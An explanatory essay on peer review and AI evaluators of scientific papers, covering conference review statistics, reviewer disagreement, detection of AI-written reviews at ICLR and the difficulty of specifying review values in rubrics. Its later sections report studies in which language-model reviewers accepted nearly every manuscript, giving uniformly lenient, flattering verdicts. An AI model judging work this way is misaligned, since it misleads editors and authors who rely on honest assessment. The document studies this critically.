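# Specifying the values of peer review for AI systems that evaluate scientific work

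## How scientific papers are judged and where AI has entered

In peer review, researchers assess the work of others in their field, usually before a journal publishes it, a conference presents it or a funding agency pays for it. The earliest record of an editor reviewing papers before publication dates from 1665, at the Royal Society of London, but review by outside experts became common only in the middle of the twentieth century. Reviewers are mostly unpaid, and they advise the editor or committee that makes the decision.

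AI systems now help judge scientific papers. An *AI reviewer* is a system built on a large language model that reads a paper and produces a critique, a score or both. The wider term *AI evaluator* covers any AI system that judges scientific work, including those that check papers for errors and those that score the output of automated research. Much of the evidence about them comes from machine-learning conferences, which have tried AI reviewing on a large scale and in some cases publish their reviews.

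### One paper from submission to decision

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the conferences that make their reviews public. The call for papers for ICLR 2027 set the abstract deadline at 18 September 2026 and the full-paper deadline a week later. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not see each other's names. At the end, ICLR publishes the authors' names, even on rejected papers.

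The organisers first do a desk check, rejecting papers that break the rules before any expert reads them. They may reject a paper because it reveals its authors or exceeds the page limit. For 2027, ICLR also rejects papers at random from authors who exceed a quota. Each remaining paper goes to about four reviewers, who each write a summary, list strengths and weaknesses, ask questions and give a rating. Many venues ask for *criterion scores*, which are marks for single qualities such as soundness, and an *overall score* that recommends acceptance or rejection.

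For 2027, authors were to receive their reviews on 5 November and had until 18 November to respond. The reviewers then discuss the paper with the *area chair*, the senior conference member who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Decisions were due on 16 December. Weighing the reviews takes judgement because reviewers agree so little. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.18 between the scores that pairs of reviewers gave the same ICLR 2026 paper before discussion, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

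ICLR (2026) reports that its previous edition received 19,525 valid submissions. The organisers desk-rejected 779, and authors withdrew 5,042. Of the 13,763 papers that reached a decision, 5,355 were accepted. ICLR gives the acceptance rate as 27.4% of all valid submissions; among papers that reached a decision, it was 39%. Many authors probably withdrew after seeing poor reviews. If so, the reviews effectively eliminated many papers before an area chair made a decision.

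Journals take papers all year, and an editor typically picks one to three referees, who do not confer with each other. The editor can also ask for a revision and send it back to the same referees, sometimes more than once, whereas a conference usually has a single round and a fixed date. Grant panels differ even more from conferences. A funding agency often recruits its panel before the applications arrive, and an agency official makes the final choice. The panel judges a plan that has no results to check yet, so an evaluator that is good at finding errors in finished experiments would have little to work on.

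### What a language model is and how people steer it

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train it on huge amounts of text to predict the next fragment of a passage from the fragments before it. To write a review, the model takes in the paper's text and a request, then generates the review one fragment at a time. Each step usually involves some randomness, so the same paper can get different scores on different runs.

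*Prompting* steers the model through the text it receives, for example by pasting in a conference's reviewer guidelines, without changing its weights. *Fine-tuning* changes the weights by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as past papers paired with their reviews. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training shifts the weights towards answers that score well. Whoever designs the score therefore decides what the model learns to do. A common version uses human preferences, with annotators picking the better of several answers.

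With *retrieval*, the system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can compare a paper with literature that was missing from its training data. This matters most for judging whether an idea is new.

### Six roles for an AI evaluator

AI evaluators can differ in how directly they affect the decision on a paper. Before the 2026 deadline, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) gave authors access to Google's Paper Assistant Tool, and only the authors saw its comments. Such comments can still affect the decision indirectly if they lead authors to change the paper. When the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered an earlier version of the tool, 31% of the responding authors with experimental results said the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments. The organisers and Google published that figure together,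 and it covers only authors who chose to answer.

Language models can help reviewers. For each paper in a 2026 experiment, NeurIPS randomly assigns each participating reviewer to work without a language model, use one freely, or use one with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. A model can also comment on a person's draft review, as in a trial at ICLR 2025, or write a separate review, as in the 2026 pilot of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

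Screening can get a paper rejected outright. ICLR 2026 ran an automatic check for references to publications that do not exist. The checker raised many false alarms (a translated title could trigger one), so at least three people looked at every flagged paper. The organisers desk-rejected those with confirmed fabrications. AI also scores papers within automated research, outside any conference. The AI Scientist, a program that the company Sakana AI released in 2024, writes whole machine-learning papers and grades them with an automated reviewer.

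| Role | Example | Can the output affect the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback to authors | Google's Paper Assistant Tool at NeurIPS 2026 | Only through changes the authors make; reviewers and chairs never see it |
| Help for a reviewer | The three-condition experiment at NeurIPS 2026 | Yes, through the review that the person submits |
| Feedback on a draft review | Review Feedback Agent at ICLR 2025 | Yes, if the reviewer revises; 27% of those who received feedback did, as Baumann and colleagues note |
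| Separate AI review | AAAI-26 pilot, one AI review beside at least two human ones | Yes; committee members could read it before deciding |
| Screening | Reference check at ICLR 2026 | Yes; a confirmed flag led to rejection |
| Scoring inside automated research | The AI Scientist's automated reviewer | No venue decides anything; the score can guide what the system does next |

### More papers than experts

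Conferences have turned to these tools because submissions have risen sharply. AAAI's 2026 conference received nearly 29,000, about double the year before, according to Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026). ICML received 24,661, a rise of about 98%, according to Kommersant's *Рекорды, робототехника и эффективность* (2026). Hiemstra (2026) gave a figure of 60,000 for ICLR 2027 in a Mastodon post. That would be three times the 2026 total, but a social media figure deserves caution until ICLR's organisers publish a count.

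The growth extends beyond conferences. arXiv, the largest repository of papers shared before review, received 9,869 manuscripts in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to The Insider (2026). Since October 2026 it has limited each author to two submissions a month.

The organisers of ICLR 2027 point out that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools could play a real part in it. But they argue that someone who cannot verify a paper's main claims can now generate a document that looks like a paper. The number of reviewers has grown too. AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 while submissions doubled. Experienced reviewers are harder to add, and newcomers may miss common mistakes in experimental design. At ICLR 2026, about a fifth of submissions had no author whom the conference counted as qualified to review. Among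 papers that reached full review, those from this group were accepted at about half the rate of those with an author on the committee, although ICLR's organisers also found excellent work among them.

The load also falls on area chairs. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* describes handling 16 papers, substantially more than at any conference in earlier years, and struggling to find time for them on working days and weekends.

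### How many reviews AI already writes

Some reviewers delegated their reviews to language models before any conference offered them one. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) gives the best-known estimate. Pangram sells software that detects AI-written text. Emi used its EditLens model to sort the ICLR 2026 reviews into five classes, from fully human-written through three degrees of AI editing to fully AI-generated. The fully AI-generated class contained 15,899 reviews, or 21% of the 75,800 that Baumann and colleagues later analysed with the same labels. More than half of all reviews showed some AI involvement.

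To check whether the detector mistakes human prose for machine prose, Emi ran it on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated. Pangram was testing its own detector, which is a reason for caution, but the margin is wide. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 76 false labels among 75,800 human reviews, far fewer than the 15,899 reviews it labelled fully AI-generated. In an outside test of a later version, reported in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the detector flagged 2 of 20,100 control pages. By contrast, *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports false-positive rates above 99% for some older statistical methods on academic writing by non-native speakers.

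Detectors are less reliable at telling AI-edited text from AI-written text. ICLR let reviewers use a model for spelling and grammar, and a reviewer might form every judgement alone and then have a model turn rough notes into paragraphs. In *SnapJudge* (2026), a version of EditLens detected 13% or less of the passages that AI had lightly polished and 65% of those it had heavily polished. The detected passages were not necessarily labelled "fully AI-generated", since EditLens also has a middle range for edited text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 80 to 85% of AI-refined texts, depending on the threshold. Some of the 15,899 reviews may therefore contain a reviewer's own opinions, written up by a model.

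Emi answers that AI-generated reviews also gave higher scores, which suggests that reviewers had delegated the verdict as well as the writing. The higher scores do suggest this, but lenient or hurried reviewers may also be the most likely to use a model, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

To check the labels, Baumann and colleagues searched 159,775 author comments and found 58 cases in which authors accused a particular review of being AI-written. The detector had marked 50 of these reviews as fully AI-generated and 2 as fully human. This is encouraging, but it covers only reviews that had provoked an accusation, and some authors may have looked up a review before complaining, because Pangram had put its labels online in November 2025. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* also reports that the detector missed some plainly machine-written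 reviews.

ICML 2026 banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited help. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, which did not rely on detectors. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a model anyway. This is close to Emi's 21%, but it counts people who admitted to any use, however small, and most of the conference's 17,000 reviewers did not answer. ICML's organisers also marked the PDFs so that reviews generated from them could be detected, and flagged only about 1% of reviews as breaking the ban.

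The evidence makes it reasonable to estimate that models wrote most of the text in a fifth of ICLR 2026 reviews. That figure is a much less reliable estimate of how many verdicts came from models.

### What it means for an evaluator to be aligned

An AI evaluator is aligned with the aims of peer review to the extent that it rewards papers only for the qualities that review is meant to find. The organisers of ICLR 2027 name two of these qualities. One is correctness, meaning that convincing evidence supports the main claims, and the other is significance, meaning that the finding is new, unexpected and important. If two versions of a paper report identical experiments but one is written in smoother English, an aligned evaluator gives both the same mark for correctness. If someone then introduces an error into the central proof, the mark should fall, however well the paper reads.

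*Value specification* means stating such qualities precisely enough that a system can apply them and other people can check whether it has. Testing only whether the evaluator agrees with human reviewers or predicts which papers are accepted skips this step. Acceptance is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the quality one cares about, and a system could predict it fairly well by learning which topics are in fashion.

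Good general behaviour does not make a model a good reviewer. Verma led a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, using prompts based on the field's reviewer guidelines. The models leaned strongly towards benevolence and tolerance of other views, which are reasonable traits for an assistant. Four accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds.

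Verma compares these rates with the conference's own, which was under 25%. The comparison is rough, because the models had no target acceptance rate and the 137 manuscripts may have been stronger than the average submission, so a two-thirds acceptance rate could be less lenient than it seems. Accepting nearly everything is harder to excuse, since it would tell an area chair with room for a quarter of the papers almost nothing about which ones to take.

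## What peer review is for and where its aims conflict

Authors, editors, other researchers and the public want different things from peer review. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* (Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, 2025) describes several functions of peer review, including the seven aims below.

| Aim | What reviewers and editors try to do | Who depends on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Check that the methods are sound and the conclusions follow from the evidence | Researchers who will build on the result |
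| Novelty | Establish that the paper adds something the field did not already have | Readers with little time, and earlier authors who deserve credit |
| Significance | Judge how much the addition matters, if it is true | Readers and funders deciding what to pursue |
| Fairness | Apply the same standard whoever wrote the paper | Authors without a famous name or institution |
| Timeliness | Decide while the result is still useful | Fast-moving fields, and authors on short contracts |
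| Useful feedback | Show the authors how to improve the work | Authors, including those whose papers fail |
| Public trust | Give outsiders a good reason to rely on published findings | Journalists, policy makers and patients |

A paper's novelty is often a poor guide to its significance. A second trial of a common drug may find nothing new and still matter to millions of patients, and the first measurement of an obscure quantity may matter to almost nobody. Public trust is an unusual aim because people can trust peer review more than its performance on the other aims justifies. Journalists often treat "peer-reviewed" as a sign that a finding is sound, although reviewers miss most of the errors that experimenters plant in manuscripts to test them.

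### Shared values, different verdicts

Some of these aims have roots in the four norms of science that the sociologist Robert Merton set out in 1942. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) lists them as communalism, universalism, disinterestedness and organised scepticism. Organised scepticism is close to rigour because it means colleagues examine a claim before accepting it. Universalism supports fairness by putting method above authority. Communalism, the open sharing of findings, favours timeliness. Disinterestedness gives editors a reason not to send a paper to a rival or close friend of the author.

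None of the four norms requires work to be new. Much of the pressure for novelty comes from how scientists earn recognition. *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (Heesen and Bright, 2021) describes the priority rule, under which the first person to publish a discovery gets credit for it.

Merton wrote about scientists' conduct, while the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn wrote about how they choose theories. In a 1977 essay, Kuhn named five values that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (the capacity to lead to new findings). He argued that scientists can hold all five and still choose different theories.

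Each of the values used to judge scientific work is imprecise. Copernicus put the sun at the centre of the planetary system, where Ptolemy had put the earth. Predicting a planet's position took about as much calculation under either system, but Copernicus could explain the broad pattern of planetary motion with fewer circles. His system was therefore simpler if simplicity means using fewer circles, but not if it means needing less calculation. The values can also conflict. The earth-centred system fitted the accepted physics of the time and the sun-centred one did not, so an astronomer who put consistency first had a respectable reason to reject Copernicus.

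*A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (Lee, 2012) argues that some disagreement between reviewers is appropriate, because experts in the same discipline can differ over how to interpret and apply the criteria they share. Researchers who measure agreement between reviewers usually treat low agreement as a serious failing.

### How far reviewers agree

Kuhn's argument gives a reason to expect some disagreement among careful reviewers, but no estimate of how much. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. For studies that used Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, the mean was 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.21).

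Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each recommend a quarter of all manuscripts. If they decided at random, both would say yes to about 6% and both would say no to about 56%, so they would agree on roughly 62%. A kappa of 0.17 means that their actual agreement is 17% of the way from this figure to 100%. They therefore agree on about 69%, or six or seven more manuscripts in every 100 than they would by chance.

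Bornmann and colleagues also found that larger studies reported lower agreement, and concluded that studies reporting high agreement are less credible. Agreement among reviewers of grant applications is no higher in most studies. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites reliabilities of about 0.19 to 0.23 for single reviewers, although one study that modelled more of the process reported 0.80. Choosing reviewers differently may not raise agreement much. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found mostly small associations between agreement and factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other.

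These figures describe individual reviewers, whereas a conference decides by committee, after several reviews and a discussion. NeurIPS has twice tested whether its committees are more consistent than individual reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one through two separate committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random, but divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Submitting authors answered each set of reviews separately.

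Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report on the 2021 repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The organisers drew a new pair of committees for each paper this time and did not tell the reviewers about the experiment. In both years, a paper was generally accepted if either committee chose to accept it.

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
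| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580, including 118 that authors withdrew |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

A second committee would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 figure is imprecise because each committee accepted only 43 or 44 papers, but the much larger 2021 sample produced almost the same result. Submissions had grown more than fivefold between the two years, so growth alone doesn't seem to have made the decisions more arbitrary.

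The 2021 result corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34, twice the average for individual journal reviewers. The comparison is loose because the fields and rating scales differ, but one would expect committees to agree more often than individuals, since averaging several opinions cancels some of their individual quirks. Agreement was worst on which papers deserved an oral or spotlight presentation, the conference's marks of distinction. One committee picked 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

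A flaw in the 2021 design may have skewed the figures. Authors knew they had two chances, and for 50 papers they responded only to the reviews of the copy with the higher average score. Some differences between the two verdicts could therefore have come from these uneven responses rather than from the reviewers.

### Noise, missed flaws and differences over what matters

After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed area chairs and senior area chairs both sets of reviews for the 203 papers on which the committees had split, and received answers about 99 of them. In 48% of responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right.

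When two committees split on a borderline paper, the difference is mostly noise. One committee felt slightly more generous and could easily have decided the other way. Disagreement fell from 23% to 16% when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted decisions as consistent if a chair had marked the paper as one that could move up or down a grade. Other splits arose because one committee found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other missed. More care would settle these cases, since the problem is there whoever reads the paper. In the rest, both committees saw the same contribution and limitations but differed over how much they mattered, which is the kind of disagreement Kuhn described.

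Nobody has measured the size of each group well. Chairs from both committees responded for only 18 papers, and people who have already made a decision tend to defend it.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated the personal element in a different way, by breaking each 2014 score into three parts:

score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own view of this paper

They fitted this model to about 6,000 scores. The variance was 1.28 for the shared view, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for the reviewer's own view. After they corrected for leniency, half of the remaining variation came from opinions that the paper's other reviewers did not share.

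The personal part may account for more than half of the variance in reviewers' scores. If it were half, averaging three reviewers would cut the variance of that part to a third, and the average scores of two committees should correlate at about 0.75, which is 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3). The observed correlation was 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other during discussion. If so, their local consensus would have appeared in the model as a shared view of the paper. Discussion did little to bring separate committees together in the 2021 data, where their average scores correlated at 0.575 before it and 0.586 after it.

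### Why overall quality has no ground truth

*Ground truth* is an independently established correct answer that one can use to check a judgement. Some questions in a review have one, such as whether a proof contains a gap or whether an earlier paper reports the same result. An evaluator's comments on these questions can be right or wrong, even if it takes an expert several days to find out.

The overall score also depends on how much each aim should count. Two reviewers who agree on every fact about a careful replication and a paper with a promising idea but thin experiments can still rank them in opposite orders. No further fact about the papers would show which reviewer is mistaken. Even people who know the papers well disagree about their merits. In a survey at NeurIPS 2021, co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about the relative merits of a pair roughly a third of the time.

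Later citation counts do not settle whether reviewers judged papers correctly. Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years after the 2014 conference and found no significant correlation with reviewers' scores among accepted papers, and a weak correlation of 0.22 among rejected ones. But citations measure influence, and a paper can be influential because it is useful, fashionable or wrong in an interesting way.

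This limits what anyone can learn by comparing an AI reviewer's scores with human ones. A model that gives a paper a 4 where a person gave it a 7 may have missed the paper's main contribution, or it may put more weight on rigour than the person did.

### Three conflicts, three papers

**Rigour against novelty.** In 1936 Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen sent the journal *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. Hanna notes in *The End of Peer Review and the Matrix of Ideas* that the paper could have been highly controversial and that the editor, John Tate, hesitated over it. Tate sent it to a referee, who found a mistake. Einstein protested that he had not authorised Tate to show the manuscript to specialists, and published a substantially changed version elsewhere. That version no longer denied that the waves exist, and physicists detected them in 2015.

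A reviewer who cared mainly about bold answers to large questions could have approved the original. Insisting on rigour caused some delay and a good deal of bad temper, but the authors could repair the error, so the field lost little. The choice is harder when a paper needs evidence that its authors cannot quickly produce. The 2014 NeurIPS review form allowed for such cases by including an impact score separate from the quality score. Its example was a paper with too little evaluation that could still open a new direction of research.

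In *The dance of the naked emperors*, Mastroianni argues for favouring novelty. He calls science a "strong-link problem", meaning that progress depends on how many good papers there are, while readers learn to ignore the bad ones. This is persuasive for a speculative idea in theoretical physics, but much less so for a claim that a drug is safe, because doctors may act on a bad paper before readers have learned to ignore it.

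**Speed against thoroughness.** In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one committee chose a paper for a spotlight and another rejected it. The conference finally rejected the paper because of what the organisers considered a fatal flaw. With only the first committee, NeurIPS would have presented it as one of the highlights of the year. The conference also rejected three papers that one committee had accepted as posters, for the same kind of reason.

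Catching these papers meant reviewing a tenth of the submissions twice, which added about 10% to the committee's workload. Reviewing every paper twice would double the workload, and conferences already struggle to find experts. The alternative is for review to take longer. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite median times from submission to publication of between 70 and 558 days for biomedical manuscripts, and point out that delay is hardest on researchers with temporary jobs. An AI evaluator that reads a paper in minutes could ease this conflict if people can check its findings quickly, but if most of its warnings are false, it gives the experts more to read.

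Consistency in peer review can conflict with diversity of opinion. One paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 went on to collect more citations than all but two of the papers it accepted that year. That doesn't prove the rejection was a mistake, but it is a reason to be glad that other venues could make their own decisions about the paper.

Authors reasonably want consistency, since it seems unfair for a career to depend on which reviewers a paper happens to get. But reviewers can easily be consistent without judging papers well. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that accept papers according to how many references they contain. The committees would agree perfectly, but their decisions would be worthless. If reviewers are going to make mistakes, it helps if their mistakes vary, because a paper that one group undervalues can then be accepted by the next. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment,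 one committee accepted about 15% of the papers that the other rejected.

Kuhn made a similar point about whole fields. If every scientist applied the same rule to a young theory, they would all abandon it or all adopt it at once, and nobody would be left to work on the alternative. A widely used AI reviewer could accidentally cause this. Baumann and colleagues found that the scores of different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. Resubmitting a rejected paper to another venue would achieve much less if the same model, or a closely related one, reviewed it there.

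### The case for publishing first

Heesen and Bright conclude from evidence like this that journals should stop reviewing papers before publication. Authors would instead post their work in an open archive when they thought it was ready, and could update it in response to comments. Journals would review papers that were already public and select some for curated collections. Heesen and Bright compare the two systems by how efficiently each produces knowledge, so they make no overall assessment of fairness.

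They expect that results would reach other researchers sooner, scientists could decide for themselves how much time to spend reviewing, and libraries would save on subscriptions. Careers would depend less on a few editors and more on how the wider field eventually received the work. They expect no loss in sorting good papers from bad or in catching fraud, because they find little evidence that review does either well. They are unsure whether outsiders would lose a useful guarantee, and whether famous authors would attract even more of the attention than they do now, a pattern sociologists call the Matthew effect. Since they judge every effect to be good, neutral or unknown on present evidence, they argue that one can prefer the change without deciding how much each effect matters.

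Their claim about sorting relies heavily on the low agreement between reviewers, so Lee's defence of disagreement threatens it. They reply that they know of no direct evidence that reasonable disagreement causes the low agreement. They add that even if it does, the approval of a few reviewers would give little information to a reader who weighs the criteria differently. This is a good answer for significance but a weaker one for rigour, since every reader wants to know if the central proof is wrong.

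The NeurIPS results also suggest that review sorts papers better than chance. In 2021, two committees reviewed the same 882 papers, and 99 were accepted by both. If the committees had chosen at random, with the same acceptance rates, they would have both accepted only about 46. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. A process that only filters out poor papers still has some value.

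Rowbottom (2022), in *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, objects that Heesen and Bright leave out the downsides of changing systems, overlook ways in which review before publication may avoid bias, and do not consider the drawbacks of having many more papers in print. The last objection has grown stronger now that arXiv has begun to ration submissions. Mastroianni would reply that readers already skip bad papers. Specialists may manage this, but only if they can recognise which papers are bad.

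If the present system has even one real benefit, Heesen and Bright's argument is not enough to reject it, because we must weigh that benefit against the delay and the cost. The balance may well vary by field. In parts of mathematics and physics, researchers already treat posting a paper on arXiv as publishing it, and journal review comes later without obvious harm. Late review is much riskier in medicine, where a doctor may rely on a paper to decide whether to prescribe a new drug.

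## Writing the aims down as criteria and weights

If conference organisers want an AI reviewer to reward rigour, someone has to define rigour, divide the definition into things a reader can look for in a paper, and turn those into an instruction. Each step requires choices that the word "rigour" doesn't settle, and some of what the organisers meant can be lost.

### From a word to an instruction

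Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) document each of these steps in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. They wanted a single set of instructions for 12 language models, so they gathered reviewer guidelines from ten sources, including NeurIPS, ICLR, *Nature* and the publisher Elsevier. They sorted the questions in them under novelty, technical quality, significance, clarity and reproducibility, with a sixth heading for everything else. They put most of what people mean by rigour under technical quality.

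| Step | What it contains |
|---|---|
| The word | Technical quality |
| Questions that venues put to reviewers | Did you check the proofs (ICML)? Are there errors, unstated assumptions or missing details (AAAI)? Are the controls, statistics and sampling appropriate (Elsevier)? |
| Items on the list | Soundness of theoretical claims; robustness of study design; appropriateness of evaluations; validity of conclusions |
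| Instruction to the model | The names of the four items, and a request for three to five strengths, three to five weaknesses and one overall score |

ICML's question is about something the reviewer did, whereas "soundness of theoretical claims" is a property of the paper, so a model can write a plausible sentence under that label without working through any proofs. The model also isn't told about controls, statistics and sampling, because it receives only the names of the items. A capable model probably knows what reviewers look for under "robustness of study design", but the designers are then relying on its idea of robustness instead of Elsevier's.

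The answer format also affects the review. A model that must list at least three weaknesses will find three even in an excellent paper, and in a bad paper it may put a fatal error in the same list as two minor complaints.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria with a description of what earns each score. Li and colleagues give the model the criteria, but the only scale is the conference's own, on which an 8 at ICLR means "Strong Accept". The instruction doesn't describe how sound a paper must be to earn an 8. The model also gives no separate score for technical quality, so nobody can work out afterwards how much a weak experiment lowered the overall score. This was reasonable for their purpose, since they wanted to see how models would weigh the criteria without being told how. A conference that used the same instruction to make decisions would be letting the model set the weights.

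A fuller rubric could require the reviewer to name the experiment or proof behind each main claim, and to award full marks only if every claim has one with a suitable control. This is much easier to check, but a study can have a suitable control for every claim and still measure the wrong thing throughout.

### Specifying a value and choosing between values

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, distinguishes value specification (deciding what a vague value means in practice) from value choice (deciding which value to favour when two conflict). Ratti is writing about scientists who build machine-learning systems, and notes that the two decisions correspond to the problems Kuhn found in theory choice.

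One of Ratti's examples of specification is parsimony with computing resources. Engineers can measure it by elapsed time, the number of arithmetic operations or the number of passes through the training data, and a system that does well on one measure may do badly on another. Ratti illustrates choice with a medical dataset. Including patients from an underserved area makes the data more representative, but their records may have many gaps, so the designers have to decide whether representativeness or data quality matters more.

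For an AI reviewer, "a rigorous paper uses a statistical test that suits its design" is a specification, and "rigour counts twice as much as novelty" is a choice. The two can be hard to separate, as another of Ratti's examples shows. The F-beta measure combines precision, the share of a system's warnings that are correct, with recall, the share of real problems that it finds:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

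The F score combines precision and recall, and reporting it without β leaves out how much weight recall was given. Suppose a batch of papers contains 40 errors. One checker flags 20 passages and is right about 16, so its precision is 0.80 and its recall is 0.40. Another flags 100 and is right about 32, so its precision is 0.32 and its recall is 0.80. With β set to 1, the first checker scores higher, 0.53 to 0.46. With β set to 2, which puts more weight on recall, the second scores higher, 0.62 to 0.44. An editor with no time to chase false alarms may well prefer the first checker, and a medical journal may well prefer the second.

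Ratti adds that tools also influence which values scientists pursue. Molecular biologists traditionally want to explain how a mechanism works. Machine-learning models of cancer genomes are too complex to read as mechanisms but good at sorting tumours into types, so researchers who adopt them drift towards classification. Something similar could happen to rubrics. A language model can easily check whether a paper links to its code but has difficulty judging whether the question was worth asking, so designers who want reliable scores will be tempted to fill the rubric with items that are easy to check.

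### An attempt to make Kuhn's values auditable

For AI safety research, Navaie tries to turn Kuhn's values into requirements that outsiders can check. In this version, accuracy and consistency require authors to match the strength of each claim to its evidence and to keep a register of uncertainties. Scope and fruitfulness require independent verification and organised attempts to break the results. Navaie also adds a new value, a margin of safety in the worst case.

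A coder scores a paper on each of the code's eight principles: 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly there, and 2 if the paper meets a stated threshold. For independent verification, one way to earn a 2 is a replication by a separate team. A coder who hesitates between two scores gives the lower one, which puts the burden of proof on the authors.

A paper's score for handling uncertainty can depend heavily on the exact threshold. In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie asked whether each substantively discussed its limitations, and nine did. A separate audit of eight papers used a rubric that required a structured register of assumptions and possible failures, along with a statement of the remaining risk, and all eight scored 0. The papers were different and both samples are tiny, but the gap probably has more to do with the two definitions than with the authors' attitudes to uncertainty.

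None of the thresholds in the scoring rubric concerns simplicity. Navaie assigns simplicity to the eighth principle, "epistemic hygiene", which covers routines for exposing bias and labelling conjecture. In the rubric, however, the eighth principle is "decision relevance", which authors meet by stating the limits of their claims, disclosing conflicts of interest and advising decision-makers.

Two coders scored three of the papers separately and reached a kappa of 0.79, far above the average of 0.17 for journal reviewers. This comparison overstates the rubric's advantage, because the 0.79 comes from only 24 pairs of scores and this version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The rubric's questions are also narrower. Two people who look up whether a dataset has a permanent identifier, for example, will usually find the same answer. Navaie accepts that the practices in the rubric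 "may track but do not equal research quality". A precise rubric can therefore raise agreement by replacing the question people cared about with an easier one.

### What models do when the instructions are silent

Any instruction leaves gaps, and a model fills them with tendencies learned in training. For example, the prompts in *All Accept, No Reject* (Verma and Landrum, 2026) gave six OpenAI models no target acceptance rate. Verma and Landrum report that the four most lenient models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini) accepted more than 98% of the manuscripts. They describe the rate of about 67% for o3 and GPT-5 as close to the human benchmark, but that benchmark is much more favorable to the models than the conference's overall acceptance rate.

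A model can match the human acceptance rate while accepting different papers. If people accept 67% of a set and a model picks 67% of it at random, the two will agree on about 56% of the papers. Verma and Landrum found that all six models agreed very poorly with the human decisions, including the two whose acceptance rates were close to the human rate.

To look for a cause, they gave the models Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which people rate how closely they resemble short descriptions of someone with particular goals. The answers fall into four broad groups of values. All six models stressed self-transcendence (concern for others) and openness to change. They played down conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and self-enhancement (power and achievement). Verma and Landrum argue that this profile does not fit the values behind peer review.

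The profile can't explain why o3 and GPT-5 rejected a third of the papers, because the models that rejected almost none had the same profile. A model's description of itself may also be a poor guide to how it treats a manuscript. The argument is still appealing, because a reviewer has to hold authors to a standard and disappoint most of them. A more direct test would be to instruct the same model to put standards ahead of kindness and see whether it rejects more papers, and whether those are the weaker ones.

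Li and colleagues provide better evidence that models differ in their defaults, because they gave the same instructions to models from five developers. They used 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. On the ICLR 2025 papers, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 1.81 points higher than the human reviewers on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.54 points lower. Llama gave 97% of these papers an 8 or more, while GPT-5.4-mini gave none of them an 8. A conference that picks a model without checking how generously it scores is therefore also choosing how strict its reviews will be.

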